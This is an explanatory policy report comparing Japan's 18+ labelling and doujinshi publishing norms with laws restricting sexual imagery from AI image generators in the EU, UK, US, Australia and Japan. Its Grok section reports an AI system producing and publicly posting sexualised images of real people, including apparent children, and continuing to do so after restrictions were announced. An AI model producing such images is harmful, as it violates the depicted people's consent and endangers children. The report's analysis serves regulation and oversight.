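# Japan's voluntary 18+ labelling and doujin publishing norms as a precedent for restricting sexual content in AI image generators

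## The basics of Japan's 18+ labels, doujin publishing and AI image generators

Japanese publishers print a mark on sexual comics, magazines and books to show that they are not for people under 18, and bookshops keep marked titles apart from other stock. No national law requires the mark, but publishers adopted it under pressure from parents, police and local governments. Artists who publish their own work took up much the same practice, as did the printers, event organisers and websites that serve them. This is self-regulation, in which an industry or community sets rules and applies them to itself, whether or not a government has pressed for them. The term "18+ label" covers all of these marks, from the printed "adult comic" mark to the R-18 tag on websites.

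AI image generators make or alter pictures based on a written request or an existing picture. The companies that offer them now face demands that partly resemble the ones Japanese publishers faced. Governments and campaigners want these companies to keep sexual imagery from minors, stop people from making sexual images of real people without consent, and produce no sexual depictions of minors. Japan's decades of labelling show what voluntary rules can achieve when backed by law, and where they stop being effective.

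### Doujinshi, circles and Comiket

A doujinshi is a self-published Japanese work, often a comic, sold in small numbers at events, in specialist shops or online. The word combines *doujin* ("coterie") and *shi* ("publication"). According to the Comic Market Committee (2008), the volunteer body that runs the largest doujinshi event, the form began when like-minded people in literature, fine art and academia published magazines together. Comics fans took it over and made it much bigger. The person or small group that makes and sells a doujinshi is called a circle, though today it is often just one person.

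Doujinshi normally stay outside the commercial distribution system, so the wholesalers and trade associations that can pressure a publishing company have no direct power over a circle. In the Committee's survey for the event's 35th anniversary, roughly 70% of circles lost money and another 15% broke even, so any rule for circles has to be cheap enough for a hobbyist to follow. Many circles don't need an 18+ label because they write about railways, history, music or military technology. In the Committee's breakdown for summer 2013, 19% of circles belonged to a genre called "for men", which contains much of the sexual work, though other genres contain some too.

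Comic Market, or Comiket, is a doujinshi convention held in Tokyo every August and December. The first one, in December 1975, drew 32 circles and about 700 people, roughly 90% of them schoolgirls who read girls' comics, according to Nippon.com's *Comiket*. Attendance peaked in December 2019, when about 750,000 visitors and 32,000 circles came over four days, according to the Government of Japan's *Comic Market, The World's Largest Doujinshi Convention* (2024). The August 2026 event drew about 260,000 people and 23,000 circles, according to 楊's *最大同人展C108兩日狂吸26萬人 粉絲冒雨排隊壯觀人潮曝光* (2026). It lasted only two days, so the daily crowd fell less sharply than the total, from about 190,000 to 130,000. The next Comiket, on 29–31 December 2026, will be the first three-day one in years, according to Metropolis' *Comic Market 109 (Winter Comiket 2026)* (2026).

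Minors have been part of Comiket from the start, as sellers as well as buyers. The rules in the Comic Market Committee's *Welcome to Comic Market* let anyone who has finished compulsory education, which in Japan ends at about 15, apply as a circle. The organisers therefore cannot keep sexual work from minors by checking ages at the entrance, and any separation has to happen inside the halls. They say they aim to accept as many participants and kinds of expression as they can "without violating any laws and ordinances", and they forbid items that break national laws on obscenity or child pornography.

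### Three layers of law, and where the label fits

Japan's obscenity law, Article 175 of the Penal Code, applies to everyone, adults included. Under the text reproduced in the Supreme Court of Japan's *2017 (A) 829*, anyone who distributes obscene objects or displays them in public faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to 2.5 million yen, or both. The article also covers sending obscene files over a network and storing them in order to distribute them for a fee, but not drawing an obscene picture and keeping it private.

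*Codifying Obscenity in Japan* (2012), from the CBLDF, an American charity that defends comics in free-speech cases, points out that the Code does not define "obscene". The working test comes from a 1957 Supreme Court ruling against a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Under it, a work is obscene if it needlessly excites sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's sense of sexual modesty and runs against accepted sexual morality. Defendants have complained that nobody can know in advance what counts as obscene. In 2017 (A) 829 the Supreme Court of Japan rejected that complaint and upheld the conviction of an artist who had distributed her work to only nine people, sending a data file to six financial backers and discs to three customers.

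An 18+ label does not prevent prosecution under Article 175, which applies to what a work shows, regardless of its buyers' ages. In 2002 police arrested the author, the chief editor and the head of the publishing house behind an adult comic, and the conviction became final in 2007. In the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Is Reading Manga a Bad Thing to Do?*, the manga critic Kaoru Nagayama describes the case and complains that the publisher had edited the book as carefully as any other adult comic. Nagayama is not neutral on regulation, but the legal point does not depend on the complaint.

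Youth ordinances form the second layer. Prefectures, Japan's 47 regional governments, use these laws to restrict the sale of harmful publications to people under 18. Their main tool is designation, a decision that a particular publication may not go to minors, though adults may still buy it. According to Chiba Prefecture's (2020) outline of its ordinance, nobody may sell, lend or show a designated work to a minor, and a trader who does so risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen.

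Tokyo adopted its youth ordinance fairly late. *東京都青少年の健全な育成に関する条例の制定経緯* (2014), an account of how the ordinance came about, records that the head of a federation of school parents' associations and others petitioned the metropolitan assembly in October 1963, when more than twenty prefectures already had such laws. The assembly adopted the petition unanimously, and the ordinance followed in 1964. It mattered more than the earlier ones because most large publishers were in Tokyo. According to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry essay, Tokyo's decisions influenced the whole country, while those of other prefectures had only local effect.

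Online retail has since weakened that limit. *「図書販売業者の・青少年に対する・有害指定図書の・販売」の自由とその禁止（上）*, by the legal scholar 大野 (2023), opens with a publisher that found three of its books gone from Amazon's Japanese site in February 2022. Amazon said this was because Tottori, a small rural prefecture, had designated them as harmful to minors. A rule about under-18s in one prefecture had therefore stopped adults everywhere from buying the books on that site.

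The third layer is the child pornography law of 1999, which protects real children. The current text, published by Japanese Law Translation as the *Act on Regulation and Punishment of Acts Relating to Child Prostitution* (1999), defines a child as anyone under 18 and penalises making, supplying or possessing the material. Possession for sexual purposes, an offence since a 2014 revision, carries up to a year in prison or a fine of up to a million yen. Supplying the material to the public carries up to five years in prison. *An Analysis of the Japanese viewpoint on regulatory policy* explains that the law does not cover comics, animation or games, and other countries have criticised Japan for that.

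The label belongs almost entirely to the second layer. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *青少年の健全な成長を阻害するおそれがある図書類の取扱いについて*, a short notice on handling books that could harm minors, describes Tokyo's procedure. The city asks publishers to label and wrap these books and shops to display them separately, and it calls both steps self-regulation. Officials then look at books that publishers haven't labelled or shops haven't separated. They consult trade bodies, including the associations of book publishers and convenience-store chains, and refer doubtful titles to an advisory council. If the city designates a title, shops must handle it much as they would a labelled one.

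A publisher who labels a book accepts roughly the restriction that the city could impose, but settles the matter early and privately. Labelling is voluntary, but the city can restrict books whose publishers decline to label them. The arrangement also depends on Tokyo's aim, which is to keep certain books away from minors while letting adults buy them. A label can serve that aim, but publishers can't use one to settle matters under the obscenity law or the child pornography law.

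Self-regulation can also go further than the law requires. When the child pornography law came into force in 1999, the bookshop chain Kinokuniya wrongly assumed that it covered manga and removed a range of titles from its shelves. These included *Vagabond* and *Berserk*, two well-known adventure series, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry essay. Members of the national parliament objected. A company that regulates itself has a strong incentive to be overcautious about a law it has not read carefully, which harms readers and artists who did nothing unlawful.

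### How an image generator turns a request into a picture

Most image generators grew out of a technique called diffusion. Developers collect a large number of captioned pictures and gradually add random noise, which looks like static, to each one. They then adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model can estimate the noise added to a picture, given its caption. The weights end up holding statistical patterns in how captioned things tend to look, and training does not require the model to store the pictures themselves.

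To make a new picture, the software runs the process in reverse. It converts the user's request into a list of numbers and generates random noise. The model estimates how the noise should change to better match the request, and the software makes a small correction. These steps repeat, often dozens of times, until an image has formed. If the user supplies a picture to alter, that picture guides the process along with the words. Some newer generators instead build an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text word by word. With either method, the same request can produce a different picture each time.

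Japanese publishing practice is awkward to apply to AI image generators because there is no finished work to inspect beforehand. An editor deciding whether a comic needs an 18+ label has the pages to look at. An image generator could produce an enormous variety of pictures, nearly all of which nobody has asked for yet, so its provider can only label the tool itself or judge each request and result as they come.

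The provider's ability to judge requests and results depends on where the model runs. Every request to a hosted service passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse it, examine a picture before the user sees it, ask for proof of age, close an account or quickly replace the model. For example, ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、児童性的虐待コンテンツ（CSAM）検出ツールを公開 ChatGPTで探すと24時間アカウント停止の警告も* (2026) describes an OpenAI warning system that suspends a ChatGPT account for 24 hours when its user searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI also released a tool that can detect CSAM in new and AI-generated images, which is free to vetted organisations.

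An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download, run and modify. After release, the maker can't see what users request or generate, and can't recall the copies. Users can remove a filter that came with the model, or train the model further on pictures they choose. The maker therefore has most of its influence before release, when it decides which pictures to train on, what to test for and whether to publish the files. Licence terms still apply after release, but enforcing them requires finding the violator.

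The two categories overlap in practice. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers and offer it to the public through a website. The company then has all the powers of a hosted provider, while the model's maker has none of them. Similarly, a print shop can turn a job away even though the manufacturer of its printing press cannot read what customers print.

### Restricting access and preventing creation

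Demands on image generators combine two aims that Japanese law mostly keeps separate. One is to control who may see a work that is lawful for adults but should be kept from minors. Labels, separate shelves and age checks all serve this aim, and a system can work well even if a few minors still get access. If a 16-year-old gets hold of an adult comic, the system has failed in that case, but it was still lawful to draw and print the comic.

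The other aim is to stop an image from coming into existence. An 18+ label doesn't help a real woman shown in a sexual image she never agreed to, because the image wrongs her whatever the age of its viewers. Leaks also do more harm here, because a single image can be copied without limit. According to the Japanese Law Translation text of the child pornography law, once such material has spread online, it becomes particularly difficult to restore the child's rights by deleting it.

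Japan's three layers of law match these two aims fairly well. The youth ordinances restrict access, while the child pornography law punishes making and keeping material as well as supplying it. Article 175 falls in between, since it bans distribution to anyone but does not cover private drawing. Voluntary labelling grew up around the ordinances, so most of Japan's long experience with it concerns access. That experience offers much less guidance on prevention, where the newest legal demands on AI providers are concentrated.

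The European Union has gone furthest in that direction. Since 2 December 2026 its AI Act has banned systems that generate CSAM or sexual images of people who have not consented, including "nudification" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The change came through an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as described in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines that get such material taken down. The ban also covers general-purpose generators. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such images. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, argues that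 removing content "after the harm is done" falls far short. A publisher's label, too, applies only to a picture that already exists.

Japan's government has so far preferred a gentler approach. In May 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the AI bill then under debate would prevent sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults. The minister, Minoru Kiuchi, answered that existing criminal laws would come first, and that the government would investigate and offer guidance and advice where those laws were hard to apply. The exchange appears in 国会まるごとナビ's *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか*, a guide to parliamentary debates. Tokyo has treated its publishers similarly since the 1960s, but its ordinance also allows designation if they ignore its request. The minister named no equivalent for AI providers beyond existing criminal laws.

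### Turning points, 1955 to 2026

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry essay supplies most of the Japanese dates.

- **1955:** A national campaign against "harmful books" leads publishers to tighten their own rules.
- **1957:** The Supreme Court upholds Article 175 in the *Lady Chatterley's Lover* case.
- **1964:** Tokyo's youth ordinance takes effect and the first designations follow in November.
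- **1975:** The first Comiket takes place in December.
- **1991:** Publishers introduce the "adult comic" mark; police raid shops that sell doujinshi, and Comiket loses its venue.
- **1999:** Japan passes its child pornography law.
- **2007:** The Supreme Court dismisses the final appeal in the obscenity case over an adult comic.
- **2010:** Tokyo's assembly rejects a proposal to regulate depictions of "non-existent youths", then passes a reworded one.
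- **2019:** Convenience stores remove adult magazines from sale, and Comiket draws its record crowd.
- **2022:** Image generators reach the general public, as hosted services and as open-weight models.
- **2 December 2026:** The EU's ban on AI systems that generate CSAM or non-consensual intimate imagery begins to apply.

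## Sorting sexual images by the duties that fall on AI providers

Japanese publishers put an 18+ label on a comic only to show that people under 18 should not be able to buy it. An AI provider has to work out who is in the picture before it considers the user's age. A sexual image of an invented adult may need only an age check, while the same image with a real woman's face can be illegal to make.

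### Four classes of image

A provider can sort most sexual imagery by whether it shows an identifiable real person and whether anyone in it is or appears to be under 18. This gives four classes: fictional adults, real adults, real minors and fictional minors. For real adults, the duties described here concern those who have not consented.

Adults may generally create sexual images of fictional adults, within limits such as obscenity law. The provider's main duty is to keep these images from minors through age assurance, meaning any method of establishing that a user is an adult. Japanese publishers designed the 18+ label for this class of images.

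Sexual images of a real adult who has not consented are non-consensual intimate imagery. The provider has to stop people from making these images, and has to take copies down if it also runs a site where users share them. If the person has consented, the provider's duties are much the same as for an image of a fictional adult, except that it needs some proof of consent.

Sexual images of real minors are CSAM, and neither consent nor an age check can make them lawful. National laws differ most on sexual images of fictional minors. A provider that serves several countries must either follow the strictest law everywhere or vary its rules by location.

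To sort an image, a provider can examine the user's written request, any picture the user uploads and the finished result. An uploaded photograph or a famous name usually shows that the person is real, though a generated face may still resemble a stranger by coincidence. Age is harder to determine, because the provider can judge a fictional character's age only from appearance and the wording of the request. The provider can't tell from the picture whether a real person consented to it.

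Checking age first makes sense because consent stops mattering once the provider decides that someone is a minor. A provider that mistakes a young-looking adult for a minor refuses a lawful picture and annoys a customer, but one that mistakes a minor for an adult may produce illegal material. Cautious providers will therefore refuse many lawful requests, much as Kinokuniya pulled lawful manga from its shelves in 1999.

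The table gives the main rules for each class.

| | Fictional adults | Real adults without consent | Real minors | Fictional minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally lawful; separate rules on minors' access | AI Act bans realistic intimate images, and systems that lack adequate safeguards against them | AI Act ban, with no exception for consent | Ban covers realistic images; national laws differ on drawings |
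| UK | Mostly lawful; services need effective age checks | Crime to create, request or share; 2026 Act bans supplying nudification tools | Crime to make or possess; 2026 Act adds an offence for purpose-made generators | Law on "prohibited images" extends to drawings |
| US | Mostly protected speech, unless obscene | Federal crime to publish; platforms have 48 hours to remove | Federal crime to make, share or possess | Crime if obscene |
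| Australia | Generally lawful for adults | Crime to share; regulator can order removal | Crime; some generators must guard against it | Law treats them much like images of real minors |
| Japan | Lawful, subject to Article 175 on distribution | No dedicated ban on creation; general criminal law may apply | Crime under the 1999 law | Outside the 1999 law |

### The EU's two prohibitions

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on sexual imagery. Over the next few months, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised images of real people on a huge scale. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added a ban to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament put forward its own version, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

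The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026, but its two prohibitions on sexual material have applied only since 2 December. The first covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent.

That definition covers only identifiable people, so it excludes fictional adults. The depiction must also be realistic, but the recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) apply this test to the person, not the scene. A credible face, voice or body counts even if the setting is absurd or the likeness is imperfect. Cartoonish or physically impossible bodies don't count, so a manga-style drawing of a real actress would probably fall outside this ban, though she might have a claim under other laws. The material must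 also reveal intimate parts or show explicit activity, which excludes a fake photograph of a real woman in a bikini.

Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the image. Yokota (2026) points out in *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?* that people who publish an ordinary photograph of themselves have not agreed to a sexual version of it. Labelling the result as fictional does not replace consent. The rule allows harmless edits to an existing intimate picture, such as a new background or more contrast, but an edit that exposes more of the body or changes the sexual activity shown needs new consent.

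The second prohibition covers CSAM and has no exception for consent. It uses the definition in the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, and the recitals confirm that wholly synthetic material can qualify. That definition includes realistic images of children, so a provider can't avoid the prohibition by showing that no real child was involved. The only exception is a "without right" defence, where national law provides one. That defence can cover police work and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce banned material.

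### Providers, users and reasonable safeguards

The amendment sets different conditions for companies that supply an AI system and those that use it. A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make the banned material, such as a nudification app, or a general-purpose system that makes such material foreseeably and reproducibly and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

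Professional users, whom the AI Act calls deployers, break the rule only when they use a system for the purpose of making the banned material. Accidental results don't count, and a company may keep using a poorly protected generator for lawful work. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity aren't deployers, so criminal law covers a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, while the AI Act applies to the company that supplied the tool.

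The first step for a general-purpose generator is to ask whether an ordinary user could repeatedly obtain the banned material without "significant technical modification" of the system. If so, the provider needs safeguards that reliably prevent this, taking foreseeable misuse into account. It must also correct observed or reported misuse, including ways around the safeguards.

The recitals list measures a provider could take. Before release, it could clean the training data and train the model to refuse certain requests. While the system is running, it could filter requests and results, limit what users may do, detect abuse and act on complaints. These are examples, and none is compulsory. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned output.

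Providers will find it difficult to judge how much prevention is enough, because the binding article refers to reliable prevention, the recital allows for a sufficient reduction, and neither gives a failure rate. One bad image out of millions would probably not prove a violation, because the outcome has to be reproducible. A workaround that users share and that still works weeks after being reported would be much harder to defend. The word "demonstrably" means that a provider also needs test results, not just a policy forbidding misuse. The standard follows the state of the art, so it will rise over time.

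The same test produces different duties for hosted services and open-weight models. For providers that keep control of a system, the recitals suggest tracking and reporting misuse. They also list the method of release as a factor and specifically mention open-source releases, so the maker of an open-weight model need not do what is impossible after release, but must still consider what users can do without much technical skill. The regulation doesn't specify whether switching off a bundled filter counts as significant modification, and many disputes over open-weight models may depend on that.

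Adult services can lawfully make intimate images of real people, but they need a reliable way to collect consent and show that they have it. This is much closer to a photographer keeping model releases than to a publisher labelling a comic.

The EU also began enforcing a labelling rule on the same day. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), providers of generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable format. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban on sexual material. The mark lets software identify a picture as AI-generated, but it doesn't show whether the picture is sexual or whether the person in it consented.

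Enforcement of the ban has barely begun. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban took effect. These sites are the easiest cases legally, because their purpose is to make the banned images and filtering could not make them lawful. Regulators still have to find the operators, who may be outside Europe.

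### The UK's gap and its new criminal offences

Britain had to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which was written for websites. The Act covers services where users share material with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026), which enforces the Act, explained in a February statement why many chatbots fall outside it. Pictures that a chatbot makes for one user, without searching the web, are generally exempt unless they are pornographic or other users can see them.

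Under the Act, Ofcom could investigate X for letting Grok's images spread on the social network. For the separate Grok app, it could consider whether children were able to reach pornography, but it had no power to investigate the creation of illegal images. A government consultation, DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), proposes requiring more chatbots to protect people from illegal content.

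Criminal law has moved faster. Ofcom's February statement notes that creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent has been illegal since 6 February 2026. Sharing such images was already a crime. Ministers also want to make creating and requesting them "priority offences" (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Under the Online Safety Act, platforms must take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering priority material, instead of waiting for complaints.

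The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer nudification tools, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*. Platforms must also remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. In October the Home Office issued guidance to police on the nudification offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

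A separate offence in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 covers generators made or adapted to create child abuse images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that the offence's definition of child sexual abuse material includes "prohibited images", a category from a 2009 law. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold such generators for testing. Without that authorisation, a provider can't safely check what its own model will produce. The official text of *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Part 5* (2026) still marked the generator offence for England and Wales as "prospective" in August, meaning it had not yet come into force.

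In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned platforms that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of real people. In November, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules on such material.

### The United States and Australia

The main US federal law on fake intimate images is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. A fake is covered only if a reasonable person would find it indistinguishable from an authentic picture. This standard is harder to meet than the EU's realism test, which an imperfect likeness can satisfy. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the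 victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' material have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces these requirements.

Both parts of the Act deal with publication. A generator that shows a fake nude only to the person who requested it has not published it, and the Act sets no standard for a generator's safeguards. Grok's images on X were different because they appeared in public posts. American providers face much stricter rules on images of minors, since federal law bans producing and possessing CSAM, including pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct.

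Australia comes closer to regulating the generator. A 2024 amendment to its Criminal Code made it an offence to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, punishable by up to six years in prison, or seven if the offender also made the image. The Online Safety Act 2021 lets the eSafety Commissioner, an independent regulator, order the removal of intimate images, including altered ones.

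The Commissioner also enforces industry standards that took effect in December 2024. They apply to generative AI services with a significant risk of producing the most serious illegal material, and to sites that distribute AI models. These businesses must assess the risk and take steps against CSAM in particular, or face civil penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. Australia regulated model-sharing sites about two years before the EU's ban applied, but its standards concentrate on CSAM and give adult victims less protection when images are created.

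### What Grok did, and how people counted it

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, and also controls X. In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of other people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users needed only a picture and a few words to undress people, including children, or put them in sexualised poses. The source was often an ordinary photo posted online, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. Grok both generated the images and posted many of them publicly on X.

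Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, a stronger claim than her source made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had produced over eleven days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of the full set were sexualised, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to depict children.

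The estimate for children, 23,000 out of 4.6 million, rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly a fifth in either direction. The larger problem is that the researchers' definition of "sexualised" included people in underwear or swimwear, and not every such image of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM.

In a separate, more conservative count, The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The two studies used different definitions and periods, so their totals of 1.8 and 3 million don't contradict each other. Both counts indicate that Grok was producing sexualised images faster than any human moderation team could review them one by one.

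Neither number measures how many images would break the new EU rule. The Center did not examine users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real women from pictures of invented women. Bikini images also fall outside the EU's definition unless they show explicit activity. The totals therefore mix lawful images of fictional adults with serious abuse of real people, and a provider would have to treat the two differently.

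### The restrictions and the investigations

On 9 January 2026 xAI limited image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make the images, but the change did not protect those shown in them. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

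The second restriction addressed the right problem but did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a June investigation found such deepfakes still on Grok's platform, months after xAI had promised to act. Hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones, but a provider in the EU now has to correct misuse that people report to it.

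Understaffing may explain some of this. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service was growing towards an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. In lawsuits, plaintiffs also accuse xAI of training on CSAM and leaving out industry-standard protections, but the courts have yet to rule on these claims.

Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. The European Commission instead opened an investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok as part of its service, but X did not mention the chatbot in any of its three annual risk reports. In one, it rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item".

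Vergnolle also found that X's reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of age assurance and access to the platform. An 18+ label also works by limiting minors' access. Limiting access was little use against a tool that made sexual images of children, because those children needed protection even if they had never opened X.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban when it had not enforced its existing rules. The objection is fair in the case of X, but the duty to assess risks applies only to very large platforms, so a small nudification site would escape it. The newer law also relies on that risk assessment as the starting point for supervising AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so a platform that leaves its chatbot out of the assessment weakens both laws.

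In Britain, Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Its researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March with accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened an investigation into how X and xAI had used personal data.

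Ofcom's investigation of X has produced one concrete change so far. Ofcom found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes still reach pornography on X, and X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access for the time being to concentrate on illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). In October, nine months after opening the case, it had still made no findings on intimate images or CSAM. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

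Other authorities have acted under their own laws. California's attorney general opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. None of these actions is a final ruling on what safeguards an image generator must have, and the EU and UK cases are the most likely to produce one.

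### Japan's AI law and its response

Japan's AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, is mainly a plan for promoting the technology. Parliament passed it in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. The Act requires AI businesses to cooperate with government policy. It also lets the government investigate cases in which improper use of AI has violated people's rights, and this power is the basis for the guidance and advice that Kiuchi described to parliament. The Act contains no fines, no list of banned systems and no specific rule on sexual images.

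Officials used this approach with Grok. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI policy, said the government would consider every option for preventing inappropriate images. If a company declines such a request, the AI law gives officials no equivalent of designation.

It is hard to tell whether the request achieved anything. X announced its main restriction in the same week, but regulators in Europe and elsewhere were also demanding changes, and some could impose large fines. X changed its product worldwide under this combined pressure, so the change is weak evidence of how it would respond to Japanese guidance alone.

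Japan may be moving towards penalties for some misuse of AI, but press reports describe those the government outlined on 27 November 2026 as aimed at cyberattacks. If so, they would not apply to a generator that makes sexual images of real people, and its provider would still be subject only to general criminal law and official requests.

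## Getting publishers to label their own work

In Tokyo the publisher decides whether a comic needs an 18+ label, and no official sees the book before it goes on sale. Tokyo's youth ordinance requires publishers to try to label such books but sets no fine for those that don't try. Publishers comply mostly because of what can happen to an unlabelled book afterwards and because wholesalers and shops may stop carrying it.

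### What a publisher has to judge

The ordinance sets a lower threshold for labelling a book than for designating it. The governor can designate a book that "markedly" stimulates the sexual feelings of under-18s and could harm their development. The ordinance also lists other grounds, including cruelty and incitement to suicide or crime, but every designation in the three years to March 2024 rested on the sexual one, according to the city's guide to the procedure. The publisher's duty to label leaves out the word "markedly", so on paper publishers ought to label more books than the city could designate. They can decide whether to label a book themselves or follow the judgement of a trade body.

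Officials look for candidates among unlabelled books, so a label normally keeps a title out of the designation procedure. This is only a practice, because the ordinance's clause on designation doesn't exempt labelled books. A label also puts a lighter burden on shops than designation does. Shops should try to keep labelled books from minors, but they must do so with designated books, and a shop that ignores an official warning risks a fine of up to 300,000 yen.

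However, a label can keep a magazine out of its best outlet. According to the publishers' associations' own history, by 2003 magazines depended increasingly on convenience stores, which did not stock labelled ones, so publishers of borderline titles felt unable to label them. The history ends in 2006 and gives the publishers' side, so it covers the demands they faced in more detail than whether minors still got hold of the books.

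### The ethics council and the ordinance it failed to stop

Tokyo began studying a youth ordinance in 1958 but dropped the idea when the national government dealt with the late-night cafés that had prompted it, according to *東京都青少年の健全な育成に関する条例の制定経緯*. By 1963 the pressure had returned, and parents were petitioning the assembly. Booksellers in Kofu asked wholesalers to stop sending them vulgar magazines, and in October the national retailers' federation decided not to handle 21 titles.

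On 12 December 1963, four trade bodies representing magazine publishers, book publishers, wholesalers and retailers formed the Publishing Ethics Council. Publishers already had a code of ethics from 1957, in which they pledged to defend their freedom and not to abuse it at others' expense, according to an earlier chapter of the associations' history. But they had no system for enforcing it. The new council brought in wholesalers and retailers, whose involvement turned out to matter more than the wording of any code.

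The council first tried to stop the ordinance, which the governor had asked an advisory body to consider that same month. Over the next seven months it petitioned the city, lobbied assembly members and set up a committee on self-regulation to show that a law was unnecessary. The assembly still passed the ordinance in July 1964, though with amendments that gave the trade a hearing and left inspections of bookshops to the governor's staff. The council's chair called the outcome deeply regrettable. The council then nominated its chair to the body that would advise on designations, and in December began meeting city officials every month.

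### The paper band

Designation applied to a single issue, so it did not restrict the magazine's next one. In 1965, after demands from inside and outside the trade for tighter control of sales, the ethics council agreed a rule aimed at repeat offenders. From 1 June, if Tokyo designated a magazine three times running or five times in a year, its publisher had to put a paper band on every copy, starting with the next issue. The band was pale blue or green, three to five centimetres wide, and carried a notice that shops could not sell the magazine to under-18s.

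Wholesalers refused copies that lacked the band. Before sending out the first banded issue, they asked each shop how many copies it wanted and sent none to shops that didn't order. A magazine returned to normal treatment once it had gone three times without a designation.

The order form probably had more effect than the band. Wholesalers normally sent each shop a standing number of copies unless somebody objected, but under the new rule a shop received a magazine only if it asked for it. Many of the banded magazines suspended publication or closed, although the ordinance had never stopped adults from buying them.

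The rule also affected publishers that had never joined the associations, because they could ignore an appeal to professional ethics but still needed a wholesaler. By the mid-1980s, these publishers produced many of the magazines that prefectures designated. In 1967, after other prefectures asked for similar treatment of the titles they had designated, the council drew up a national list of magazines "requiring caution". The list began with 16 titles, and wholesalers again supplied them only to shops that ordered them.

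### How comics and magazines got their marks

Publishers responded quickly to the threat of a national law in 1984. In February a member of parliament complained in the budget committee about articles on sex in magazines for girls. The prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, promised an urgent study that could include legislation, and two of the magazines suspended publication the next day. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted a bill to restrict sales. The ethics council appealed to every publisher for restraint, and the party settled for a parliamentary resolution, which lapsed when the session ended.

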